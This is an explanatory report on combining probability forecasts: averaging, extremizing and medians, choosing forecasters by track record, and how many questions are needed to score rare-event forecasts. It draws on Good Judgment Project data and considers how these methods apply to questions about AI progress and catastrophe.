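Compare each forecast with the probability that the full evidence would justify. Let b be the average error that all the forecasters share, σ² the variance of their individual errors around it, and ρ the correlation between one person's error and another's. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is then

b² + σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) × ρσ²

Only the middle term approaches zero as the crowd grows. Suppose the shared error is 10 percentage points, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.2.

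| Forecasters | Squared bias | Variance over n | Correlation term | Total | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0 | 500 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 72 | 212 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 79 | 183 | 13.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4 | 80 | 180 | 13.4 |

In a crowd of 1,000 forecasters, the first ten remove most of the error that averaging can remove, and the last 900 remove almost none. Averaging all 1,000 forecasts would give a very precise estimate that was still off by about 13 points.

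In a 2022 analysis, Satopää and colleagues found that averaging untrained people's probabilities 30 days before questions resolved improved on the typical individual's Brier score by about 0.07 (on the 0 to 1 scale) by removing noise. About 0.02 of that gain was lost because the average leaned further towards 50% and blurred together what different people knew. Among random crowds of 5 to 75 people, the larger ones did slightly better, almost entirely because they removed more noise, but their averages still leaned towards 50%.

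The trained teams shared an error on ACE's question about a lethal clash in the South or East China Sea. Their score of 1.44 was equivalent to a steady forecast of 15%, and adding more forecasters of the same kind would not have helped. Extremizing that 15% with a = 2 would have produced 3% and a worse score of 1.88. AI forecasters that average several runs of one language model have the same limit, since the runs are likely to share many of their mistakes.

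### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Averaging the log odds of three forecasts of 5%, 10% and 15% gives −2.29, or a combined forecast of about 9%. Extremizing with a = 2 lowers this to about 1%. If the event does not happen, the log penalty falls from 0.10 to 0.01. If it does happen, the penalty rises from about 2.4 to 4.6. Extremizing therefore improves the average log score only if fewer than about 4% of such events occur, and the average Brier score only if fewer than about 5% do. The original 9% would have to be at least roughly twice the actual frequency for extremizing to help.

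Forecast probabilities on ACE's questions were often too high, because forecasters tended to expect more change than occurred. Dana and colleagues reported that events the market priced at between 41% and 50% in the first half of a question's life happened only about 25% of the time. Satopää and colleagues concluded in 2022 that individual forecasts made well before the deadline were too close to 50%, and that moving them away from it reduced this bias. So part of the benefit of extremizing on ACE may have come from the stability of world politics rather than from the pooling of evidence.

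Forecasters have tended to expect too little change in AI capabilities. If they give a 9% chance of reaching a benchmark threshold when such thresholds are reached 30% of the time, extremizing the forecast to 1% raises the average log penalty from 0.78 to 1.39. Extremizing with an exponent above 1 moves every forecast towards the nearer end of the scale, so it increases the error whenever the forecast is already too close to that end.

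There is also a question about where to push from. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, a paper on combining forecasts, notes that the adjustment should, more precisely, move a forecast directly away from a prior probability, meaning the probability that people held before they saw their particular evidence. With prior log odds of L₀, the rule becomes

combined log odds = L₀ + a × (average log odds − L₀)

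The usual version assumes a prior of 50%, where L₀ is zero. Suppose instead that an event has a base rate of 10%, and three people with separate evidence in its favour forecast 15%, 20% and 25%. Averaging their log odds gives about 20%. Doubling the distance from 50% in log odds gives 6%, which is below the base rate even though all three had evidence that the event was more likely than usual. Doubling the distance from the base rate gives 35%. Many AI questions have no agreed prior, since a forecaster who starts from past frequencies and one who starts from a steep trend may choose very different ones. The choice of prior can then determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast.

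Extremizing is reasonably safe when people hold different evidence, the group has no strong shared bias, and the analyst has fitted the exponent on many resolved questions of the same kind and tested it on others. ACE met these conditions better than most settings do. Even so, Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. Fitting is also harder with long horizons and little data. In the 2022 analysis, recalibrating the average sometimes added noise to forecasts made long before the outcome, probably because the recalibration had been fitted to chance patterns in the past data.

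An exponent of 2 or 3 from geopolitics should not be applied to AI questions without testing. People who forecast AI probably rely on many of the same benchmark results, company announcements and trend charts, so their evidence overlaps and the right exponent may be close to 1. Their errors may also run in one direction. Correcting for that would require a second fitted number that moves all the forecasts up or down, as in the recalibration step that Satopää and colleagues used. This shift would help only if forecasters kept making the same mistake. Until enough varied AI questions have resolved to test these corrections, an unextremized average of recent forecasts is the safer default.

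### Very small probabilities

The choice among mean, median and log-odds average seldom matters much for forecasts between 20% and 80%, but it matters a great deal when experts disagree by orders of magnitude. Suppose five people put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 5% and 20%.

| Rule | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 5.0% |
| Log-odds average | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.1% |
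| Log-odds average with a = 2 | 0.002% |

The mean forecast is fifty times the median. Extremizing gives a forecast lower than the most optimistic expert's, which would make sense only if the five experts had largely separate evidence that the catastrophe was unlikely.

Each average hides a different part of the disagreement. The person who said 20% supplies four of the mean's five percentage points, so the mean conceals the fact that three of the five consider the risk tiny. The median conceals the worried minority: it would still be 0.1% if the highest forecast were 90%. It can also jump, since a single person moving from 0.1% to 5% would raise it fiftyfold. (Taking medians did bring a gain on the resolved questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but that is no guide to how a median behaves when a group splits into two camps.)

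The log-odds average is very sensitive to the lowest forecasts. If the most optimistic person said 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the combined figure would drop from 0.4% to less than 0.2%, although no feasible track record could show which of the two forecasts was better. A single forecast of exactly 0% would make the result zero. All 166 questions in Satopää and colleagues' test had drawn at least one forecast of 0% and one of 100%, so they changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. That was harmless on ACE, where people answered in whole percentages. Here, raising every forecast below 1% to 1% would give 2.6%, about six times the unaltered result. ACE's data therefore offer no evidence about how to combine probabilities of one in a thousand or one in a million.

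Averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when they should. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, gives an example in which exactly one of three events must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. Averaging their probabilities gives each event one third, but averaging their log odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. With a = 2, each event would fall to 19% and the total to 56%. An analyst can rescale the numbers to add up to 100%, but only with a complete list of the possibilities. For a catastrophe with several possible causes, the total would depend on whether the experts judged the causes separately or together.

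A forum comment titled *Why do you choose an arithmetic mean for aggregating these estimates?* recommends averaging log odds by default for yes-or-no forecasts, because this has performed better in practice and because evidence adds up naturally in log odds. But the practical record comes from questions with ordinary probabilities. The theoretical argument works if the experts have noisy readings of the same evidence, but it is much weaker if they hold rival theories of how the world works, at most one of which is right. Suppose five experts hold rival theories and their forecasts of a catastrophe have an arithmetic mean of 5%. If each is equally likely to have the right theory, the probability of the catastrophe is that mean. Expected losses are proportional to probability, so the mean is also the figure to use in deciding how much to spend on prevention. A published average still needs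 the individual forecasts beside it, because five experts who all said 5% would produce the same mean, but new evidence about which theory was right would then be worth far less.

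## Choosing forecasters by track record

Much of the gain from combining forecasts came from giving more weight to people with good records. This helps only if a good record reflects lasting skill. The Good Judgment Project tested that by identifying its best forecasters each year and checking how they did the next year.

### How the selection worked

Each season lasted about nine months and usually had more than 100 questions. When it ended, the researchers named the top 2% of forecasters in each experimental group "superforecasters" and invited them to join elite teams for the following season. Rank was the only criterion, according to *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023). It depended on Brier scores in the polls and on earnings in the markets. People who skipped a question received their group's median score for it, so nobody could move up the rankings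 just by avoiding hard questions.

### Skill or luck

The top 2% of any large contest will include people who were lucky, and their luck won't carry over to the next one. The group's average score should therefore fall back towards the overall average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If scores in two seasons have a correlation of r, the leaders should keep a fraction r of their lead. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. The next season, they should average about 1.6 above it if r is 0.65, or 1.0 if r is 0.4.

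The correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters, and roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year. AI Impacts takes both figures from *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner. The project's main paper on the elite teams, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015), reports that superforecasters showed no regression to the mean two years in a row.

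Selection alone does not explain these results. If scores were normally distributed and had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, only a little over a quarter of one year's top 2% would finish in the top 2% again. Either the superforecaster title was easier to keep than to earn, or the elite teams made their members better. Some regression to the mean is unavoidable when luck plays any part in selection, and the second explanation would also account for its absence here. The Association for Psychological Science's research summary, *Superforecasters*, notes that members of elite teams were more likely than others to share news and ask their teammates questions. The project's paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", though nobody knows in what proportions.

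Forecasters outside the elite teams provide cleaner evidence of skill. Mellers and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of them, comparing each person's score on a question with other people's scores on it. After the first 25 questions had closed, they selected the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had tried an average of 15 of those questions. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores stayed about half a standard deviation apart.

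The same study reports an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.88, where 1 would mean that the scores contained no random variation. Alpha tends to rise with the number of questions, and 0.88 over 199 questions implies an average correlation of only about 0.04 between a person's relative scores on any two of them. One excellent forecast is therefore almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill. Some of the consistency also came from the experiment itself, since people in teams had an advantage on every question.

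Atanasov and Himmelstein avoided that problem by studying 515 people who forecast alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves, and the scores on the two halves correlated at 0.74. Across seasons, however, leaderboard ranks correlated at only 0.37 in one pair of years and 0.44 in the next, well below the book's 0.65. Market earnings correlated at 0.25 and 0.18. Forecasting skill is real, but a track record becomes less informative with age, and scored polls identify skill better than market profits do.

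### Traits and habits of accurate forecasters

The table gives correlations with accuracy from both studies. A positive number means that people with more of the trait or habit forecast better.

| Trait or habit | Mellers and colleagues, 743 people | Atanasov and Himmelstein, up to 515 people |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Average size of a change in forecast | not reported | −0.45 |
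| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 | not reported |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | did not apply |
| Intelligence tests, combined | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Probability training | 0.17 | not reported |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Number of questions answered | −0.07 | −0.25 |
| Advanced degree | not reported | about 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | not reported | 0 |

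Tests that people could take before the tournament predicted accuracy only moderately well. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together had a correlation of 0.31 with accuracy, which accounted for about 10% of the differences in accuracy between people. Two habits, updating and deliberation, accounted for 29%. Adding teamwork and training to all of these brought the total to 41%.

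Intelligence probably matters more than these figures suggest, because almost everyone in the sample was bright, and a narrow range of intelligence weakens its correlation with accuracy. On a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers, the volunteers averaged 2.10 correct, close to the 2.18 of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The correlation between accuracy and one of the intelligence tests fell as the volunteers gained practice, from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50.

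Tetlock's 2005 study of experts found that "foxes", who draw on many ideas, were better calibrated than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. In ACE, however, the difference between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that once a trait becomes famous, people learn which answers to a questionnaire about it make them look good.

### Why frequent updating ranks so high

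The average participant made only 1.58 forecasts per question, so many people must have answered once and never returned. This hurt their scores, because uncertainty usually falls as a deadline approaches. Suppose two people give an event a 30% chance, and it does not happen. One never changes the forecast and scores 0.09 on the 0 to 1 scale. The other spends equal periods at 30%, 20%, 10% and 3%, and gets a better average score of about 0.035. The second person may have lowered the forecast only because time was running out.

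To test why frequent updaters were more accurate, Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question. The benefit of updating vanished, while accuracy remained strongly linked to intelligence and the other traits. When they scored only the last forecast, the benefit of updating grew. Frequent updaters therefore did better because they revised their forecasts, not because they started with better ones.

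That doesn't mean that every extra update helps. People who often re-entered the same number were no more accurate than others, and those who made large changes were much less accurate. For someone whose probabilities are consistent over time, the squared changes should add up, on average, to

p(1 − p)

where p is the first forecast and the last change is the jump to 0 or 1 when the question resolves. Someone who starts at 20% should therefore average a total of 0.16. An analysis of the ACE data by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which Atanasov and Himmelstein summarise, found that most forecasters moved more than they should have. Many small changes suggest that a person is following the news, while repeated large ones suggest overreaction.

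### Finding talent before the answers arrive

Waiting for 100 questions to resolve is slow, and impossible if the questions concern the next century. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore compared measures that need no outcomes. The best was the proxy score, which replaces the outcome with the crowd's combined forecast, c:

proxy score = 2(p − c)²

A lower proxy score is better and means that a person's forecast, p, is closer to the crowd's forecast, c. If c is the true probability of the event, the person's expected Brier score worsens with the squared gap between p and c, so the people closest to the crowd should also be the most accurate. On ACE's questions, they usually were. Proxy scores for people's first forecasts on half of their questions had a correlation of 0.52 with their accuracy on the other half. The correlation was only somewhat higher, at 0.62, for the actual accuracy of those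 first forecasts, which could not be measured until the answers were known.

Atanasov and Himmelstein combined all the measures that don't require known outcomes in one model. Proxy scores contributed most, and bold first forecasts and frequent updating also helped. Political knowledge, education, open-mindedness and self-rated expertise added nothing.

But proxy scores reward agreement with the crowd, so they fail when the crowd shares an error. Suppose the crowd gives 10% to a set of events that happen 40% of the time. A forecaster who also says 10% gets a perfect proxy score, and one who correctly says 40% gets a poor one, so the method would choose the first. But the first forecaster's average Brier score is 0.33 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is worse than the second's 0.24.

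Atanasov and Himmelstein acknowledge that proxy scores may miss accurate people with unusual views. They still rate this type of measure as the most useful for an imagined public tournament on existential risk, with questions lasting up to a hundred years, because there would be few outcomes to score. The case for using it there depends on the crowd being roughly right, and people disagree about whether it is.

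### Bias, information and noise

A person can forecast better by being less biased, by knowing more or by being less erratic. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a model in *Bias, Information, Noise* to separate these three sources of accuracy. They introduce it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and people forecast the chance of two heads.

- With no further information, the right forecast is 25%.
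- A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails. The forecasts vary, but the variation follows the outcome, so it reflects **information**.
- A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%. This is **bias**, a consistent error in one direction.
- A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one also switches between 50% and 0%. The average is still 25%, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is **noise**.

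The full model gives each event a hidden number, Z, which adds up all the evidence for and against it, including evidence that has not yet appeared. The event happens if Z is above zero. Z has a bell-shaped distribution with a variance of 1, and its mean depends on how common such events are. Each forecaster sees an imperfect version of Z, called X:

bias = average of X − average of Z

information = covariance of X and Z

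noise = variance of X − covariance of X and Z

Information runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing everything). The model assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, so they report

forecast = Φ(X ÷ √(1 − information))

where Φ is the standard function that turns a position on a bell curve into a probability. Without this assumption the data could not separate the three components, because forecasters who knew their own faults would correct for them.

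Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to ACE's yes-or-no questions, using the forecasts in place 30 days before each question resolved. Because they coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, positive bias means expecting too much change.

| | Untrained, alone | Trained teams | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
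| Noise | 1.02 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Brier score, 0 to 1 scale | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Satopää and colleagues measured each component's effect by changing one group's values to the other's, one at a time, and recording how much the expected Brier score improved. Because the order of the changes affects the result, they averaged over all six possible orders. Moving from trained teams to superforecasters improved the expected score by 16.9% through less noise, 10.0% through less bias and 6.4% through more information. Less noise therefore accounted for about half of the total improvement. They suggest that "discipline may matter more than creativity", whereas earlier work from the same research group had stressed superforecasters' talent for spotting subtle clues.

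The exact shares are less certain than they look. The model counts overconfidence as noise, although many people would call it a bias. It also fits the data imperfectly, since its values for untrained people imply an average Brier score of about 0.25, but those people scored 0.19. One possible reason is that the researchers had to change forecasts of 0% to 0.01%, which is so far out on the bell curve that a few such forecasts could inflate the estimate of noise.

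The result suggests that selecting forecasters by track record matters less when averaging a large group than when relying on one person. The superforecasters' largest advantage was lower noise, and a large crowd can get much of that without selection because averaging removes noise. A crowd cannot match their extra information or lower bias as easily. In ACE, lower bias mostly meant expecting less change. A forecaster who learned that habit on world politics could do worse on AI, where forecasters usually expect too little change.

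Choosing forecasters by rank can also encourage them to report probabilities they don't believe. About ten days before questions resolved, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary trained teams, with their average forecast falling below how often changes actually occurred. Satopää and colleagues suspect that some of them were trying to win. Cutting a forecast from 5% to 0.5% slightly improves the score in the many cases where the event doesn't happen, and a competitor who wants first place may accept the occasional heavy penalty when it does. The Brier score rewards honesty for people who want the best expected score, but not necessarily for people who want the top rank.

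### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The figure appeared in a November 2013 Washington Post column by David Ignatius. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by a research consultancy, looked for the evidence behind it. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on forecasting for the intelligence community, commented on the review that someone had leaked the results to Ignatius and that the intelligence community never denied the claim.

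Later accounts, including one by Good Judgment Inc, cited an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. That paper cannot be the original source, since its forecasts ran from August 2013 to May 2014. It compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where government staff traded with points instead of money. On 139 questions, the market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

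This does not show that superforecasters beat analysts, because the two sides differed in several ways.

- **The forecasters.** The project's figure combined forecasts from a selection of its poll participants, weighted by past accuracy and other traits. Good Judgment Inc confirmed in March 2022 that the study had no group made up only of superforecasters. A 2017 paper by members of the project had wrongly described it as a test of them.
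- **The method of combining forecasts.** The project weighted and extremized its forecasts, while the analysts had only a market price. When Goldstein and colleagues compared market with market, the two sides did about equally well. The plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.
- **The choice of winner.** The 0.15 belonged to the best of about 20 methods, which the researchers identified after seeing the results. They replied that several others were within 2% of it, so this probably made little difference.
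- **The analysts.** Ruhl pointed out that an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble. Secrecy also limits how many people can join a classified market, and markets work badly with few traders.

technicalities and colleagues suspect that analysts would have closed much of the gap if someone had combined their forecasts in the same way. That seems likely, given the near tie between the two markets, but nobody has published the test. The project's volunteers also received small payments for taking part, and analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Either could explain some of the difference.

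Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc replied that most of the research in the review did not include superforecasters, so it could not show how good they were. He added that organisations get the best results by using superforecasters and experts together. His first point is fair, but it also applies to the 30% claim.

The evidence comparing the internal market with analysts' ordinary written reports is also inconclusive. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that the market had been more accurate. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five other analysts stated their own forecasts and then estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market...*, disputed the result. The accuracy of the estimates correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the five analysts' own forecasts, so the study may have measured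 how well those analysts forecast rather than how accurate the reports were. Stastny and Lehner published a response.

Public health offers the closest match between forecasters and subject experts. In the best study that technicalities and colleagues found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished extension that compared a crowd of each, the forecasters led by about 3%. Choosing people by track record therefore looks like a good way to find forecasters without relying on credentials, but the evidence that they beat experts in the experts' own field is weak.

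### When a record carries over to a new subject

A track record is useful on a new subject only if the new questions require the same skills. Mellers and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that people can develop a skill only if the environment is stable enough to learn from and they have opportunities to practise. ACE met both conditions, with 199 questions in two years and constantly updated scores. For a track record to apply to new questions, they should resemble the old ones, have similar time horizons, give regular feedback and have base rates that forecasters can look up.

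**Similar questions.** Within ACE, skill carried over between regions and types of question, but most of the questions concerned politics and economics. In Tetlock's 2005 study, a slightly harder test, experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it, and their discrimination at 0.31. Some skill carried over, but far from all of it. The evidence for technology is mostly anecdotal. In Foretell, a tournament run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a team that included Misha Yagudin, who co-wrote the review, had a relative Brier score four times better than the official team of "top forecasters".

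AI Impacts reports that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But Tetlock found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance at about five years. In his study, calibration on short-term and long-term questions correlated at 0.53, so people who were well calibrated on one kind were often well calibrated on the other. Forecasters who do better than others at five years may still be inaccurate.

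**Feedback and base rates.** Forecasters need to see results to discover that a rule has stopped working. They also need relevant past cases, since Satopää and colleagues point out that reducing bias may require an estimate of how often such events occur. Questions about AI differ widely in how much feedback and how many relevant past cases they provide.

| Question about AI | Similar to ACE? | Horizon | Feedback | Base rate |
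|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a legislature pass a given AI bill this year? | Yes | Months | Regular | Past bills |
| What will the top score on a benchmark be in six months? | Partly | Months | Regular, but outcomes are linked | A trend instead of a frequency |
| When will a system first do a certain job unaided? | Slightly | Often years | One outcome | Only loose analogies |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe this century? | No | Decades | None in time | No agreed one |

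A strong general record is a good reason to trust someone on the first kind of question. It is weaker evidence on the second, and superforecasters underestimated AI progress in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. A record on AI questions would be more relevant, but it can also mislead. The bias, information and noise model treats questions as independent, which was roughly true of ACE, where the average correlation between forecasts on different questions was 0.12. Benchmark results tend to move together, so in a year of fast progress someone who simply expects AI to advance quickly will do well on fifty benchmark questions in a row. Such consistent scores would normally indicate skill, but here they may reflect a single lucky assumption. A better record would cover several years and include questions that could resolve "no" despite fast progress in the laboratory, such as those on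 regulation, costs and business use.

Technicalities and colleagues suggest recruiting competent machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting, because predicting new capabilities may require technical knowledge. They are only 40% confident in this view. Recruiting these professionals is still a sensible way to widen the pool, provided they are scored on the same questions as everyone else. They may know things that generalists don't, but self-rated expertise did not correlate with accuracy in ACE, so their confidence can't replace a track record.

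For the last two rows of the table, the only available track records come from shorter-term or easier questions. Tetlock's correlation of 0.53 is some reason to prefer people who have done well on those questions. But his experts' questions ran to about five years and concerned familiar kinds of events, so the correlation is weak evidence about who can judge an unprecedented event decades away.

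## Calibration, precision and the scoring of rare events

Forecasts of catastrophe often differ by factors of ten or a hundred at probabilities near zero. ACE's forecasters rarely had to make such fine distinctions, and their most confident forecasts were less reliable than their good overall calibration suggests. Even a perfect forecaster would need a very large number of questions to show that 1% was a better answer than 0.1%.

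### How well calibrated ACE's forecasters were

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three seasons. It measured confidence as the probability each person gave to the answer they thought most likely, and compared this with how often that answer was correct. Confidence averaged 65.4% and the answers were correct 63.3% of the time, so forecasters were overconfident by about two percentage points. An earlier review of laboratory studies had estimated overconfidence at 9%.

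| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by lowering people's confidence, and teamwork mainly by making them right more often. People in their third season were about as well calibrated as people in their first, and people who rated themselves experts on a question were not noticeably better calibrated than those who did not.

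The average error was small, but it was larger for the most confident forecasts. People claimed to be certain in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, so they were wrong twice as often as expected. The worst of these forecasts were made early in the period when a question was open. On a yes-or-no question, 95% confidence in "no" is the same as a 5% forecast of "yes", so these results are also a reason for caution about small probabilities.

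The project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time, but that figure does not measure calibration. Fitting the extremizing exponent to past questions should have corrected any general tendency for the forecasts to be too extreme or too close to 50%. However, a single exponent cannot correct the middle of the probability scale and its ends separately.

People who assess political risks for a living are often much less well calibrated than ACE's volunteers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) examined more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. They answered different questions from the volunteers, so the comparison can't show why they did worse, but it is a reason not to assume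 that an official's 5% estimate is as reliable as an ACE forecaster's.

### What rounding costs

Critics of numerical forecasts argue that a figure such as 23% adds only false precision to the word "unlikely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people, covering 380 of ACE's yes-or-no questions. (An earlier version of the analysis, which Mellers and colleagues describe, used more than 750,000 forecasts from over 1,700 people.)

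The researchers divided the probability scale into equal bins, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and scored it again. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the verbal scales that US intelligence agencies recommend. The table shows how much this rounding worsened the average Brier score.

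| Forecasters | Original score, 0 to 1 scale | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |
| Everyone | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, and it hurt the best forecasters most. Rounding to the agencies' 2015 scale, which has seven unequal categories, reduced accuracy by 0.7% for forecasters overall and 6.1% for superforecasters. Rounding to seven equal categories reduced it more.

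The percentages for superforecasters look dramatic partly because their original scores were low. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins changes it to 7% and the score to 0.005. That is about thirteen times worse, but the difference is less than 0.005.

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each person could use before further precision stopped improving their score. The average superforecaster could use about 11, each roughly nine percentage points wide. People who were more accurate, had training or worked in teams could use more bins. Education and numeracy made almost no difference.

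### Precision near 0% and 100%

This table shows that rounding forecasts to seven bins has mixed effects at the ends of the scale, below about 14% or above about 86%. The median is the result for the typical question.

| | Brier, mean | Brier, median | Log, mean | Log, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better | 1.1% better | 7.5% better |
| Superforecasters | 85.8% worse | 32.2% worse | 70.4% worse | 55.0% worse |

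On the typical question, the crowd as a whole did slightly better when the researchers replaced its extreme forecasts with 7% or 93%. The improvement was larger under the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. This fits Moore and colleagues' finding that near-certain forecasts were overconfident. But superforecasters' extreme forecasts contained useful detail, although their average loss under the log score was too variable to rule out chance.

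Friedman says on a US Holocaust Memorial Museum page that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, and the page applies this to rare events such as mass atrocities. The published figures support him for superforecasters, but not for the typical question and the whole crowd. "Very small" is also a loose description, since the lowest bin includes probabilities up to 14%.

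The study can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance. IARPA tried to avoid questions about events with a chance below 10% or above 90%, which it considered too easy. Three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, and 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers had to change forecasts of 0% to 1% and forecasts of 100% to 99% to calculate log scores.

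Equal bins also work poorly for small probabilities, because they round both 0.1% and 10% to 7%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a forum post, describes rounding or perturbing forecasts in log odds, and increasing the perturbation until the score gets significantly worse. In log odds, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 9%. This would be a fairer test, but it would still need enough rare events to score.

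### How many questions it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

Suppose a long list of unrelated events each has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster says 1% every time and another says 0.1%. The expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, so the expected gap between them is

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 per question

On any one question, the actual gap takes one of two values. If the event does not happen, the 0.1% forecaster scores slightly better, by 0.01² − 0.001² = 0.000099. If it does happen, the 1% forecaster scores better by 0.999² − 0.99² = 0.017901. Weighting these by their chances gives the same expected gap:

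0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081

The standard deviation of a quantity with two possible values is the distance between them multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the chance of the event:

(0.017901 + 0.000099) × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.001791

This is 22 times the expected gap, so luck swamps skill on any single question. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.001791 ÷ √n. For the expected gap to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance,

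n = (2 × 0.001791 ÷ 0.000081)² ≈ 1,960

The log score works the same way, with different values.

| | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1% forecaster's gain if the event happens | 0.017901 | ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001) = 2.303 |
| 1% forecaster's loss if it does not | 0.000099 | ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99) = 0.00905 |
| Expected gap per question | 0.000081 | 0.01407 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.001791 | 0.2300 |
| Independent questions needed | about 1,960 | about 1,070 |

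The log score needs fewer questions because it gives more weight to the rare cases in which the event happens. Both figures are also optimistic, because with that many questions the observed gap has only about an even chance of reaching two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions.

If a tournament had about 500 questions, as ACE did, and every event had a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who said 0.1% every time could still outscore one who said 1% every time. Under the Brier score, this would happen 12% of the time, and under the log score, 4% of the time.

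A tournament needs more questions to judge forecasts of rarer events. To tell a correct forecast from one ten times too low, it needs enough questions for about 20 events to occur if it uses the Brier score, or about 11 if it uses the log score. If the true chance of each event is one in a million, that means roughly 20 million questions with the Brier score or 11 million with the log score.

### Why always answering "no" can look excellent

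A person who answers 0% to a hundred unrelated questions about events that each have a 1% chance of happening has a 37% chance of a perfect score. On average this person gets a Brier score of 0.0100, while someone who knows the exact chance of every event gets 0.0099. The superforecasters in the rounding study averaged 0.093, so a person with no knowledge would seem to be nine times better than the superforecasters, only because the questions were easier. Under the log score, this person would have a perfect score until the first event occurred, and would then receive an infinite penalty.

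On the resolved questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual participants failed to beat a rule that always predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about improbable events that did not happen. Scores on such questions are informative only when compared with the score of a simple rule, and only after some of the events have occurred.

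### When questions resolve together

The calculation above assumed independent questions, but questions with a common cause provide less evidence. If n questions fall into groups of m, and score gaps within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

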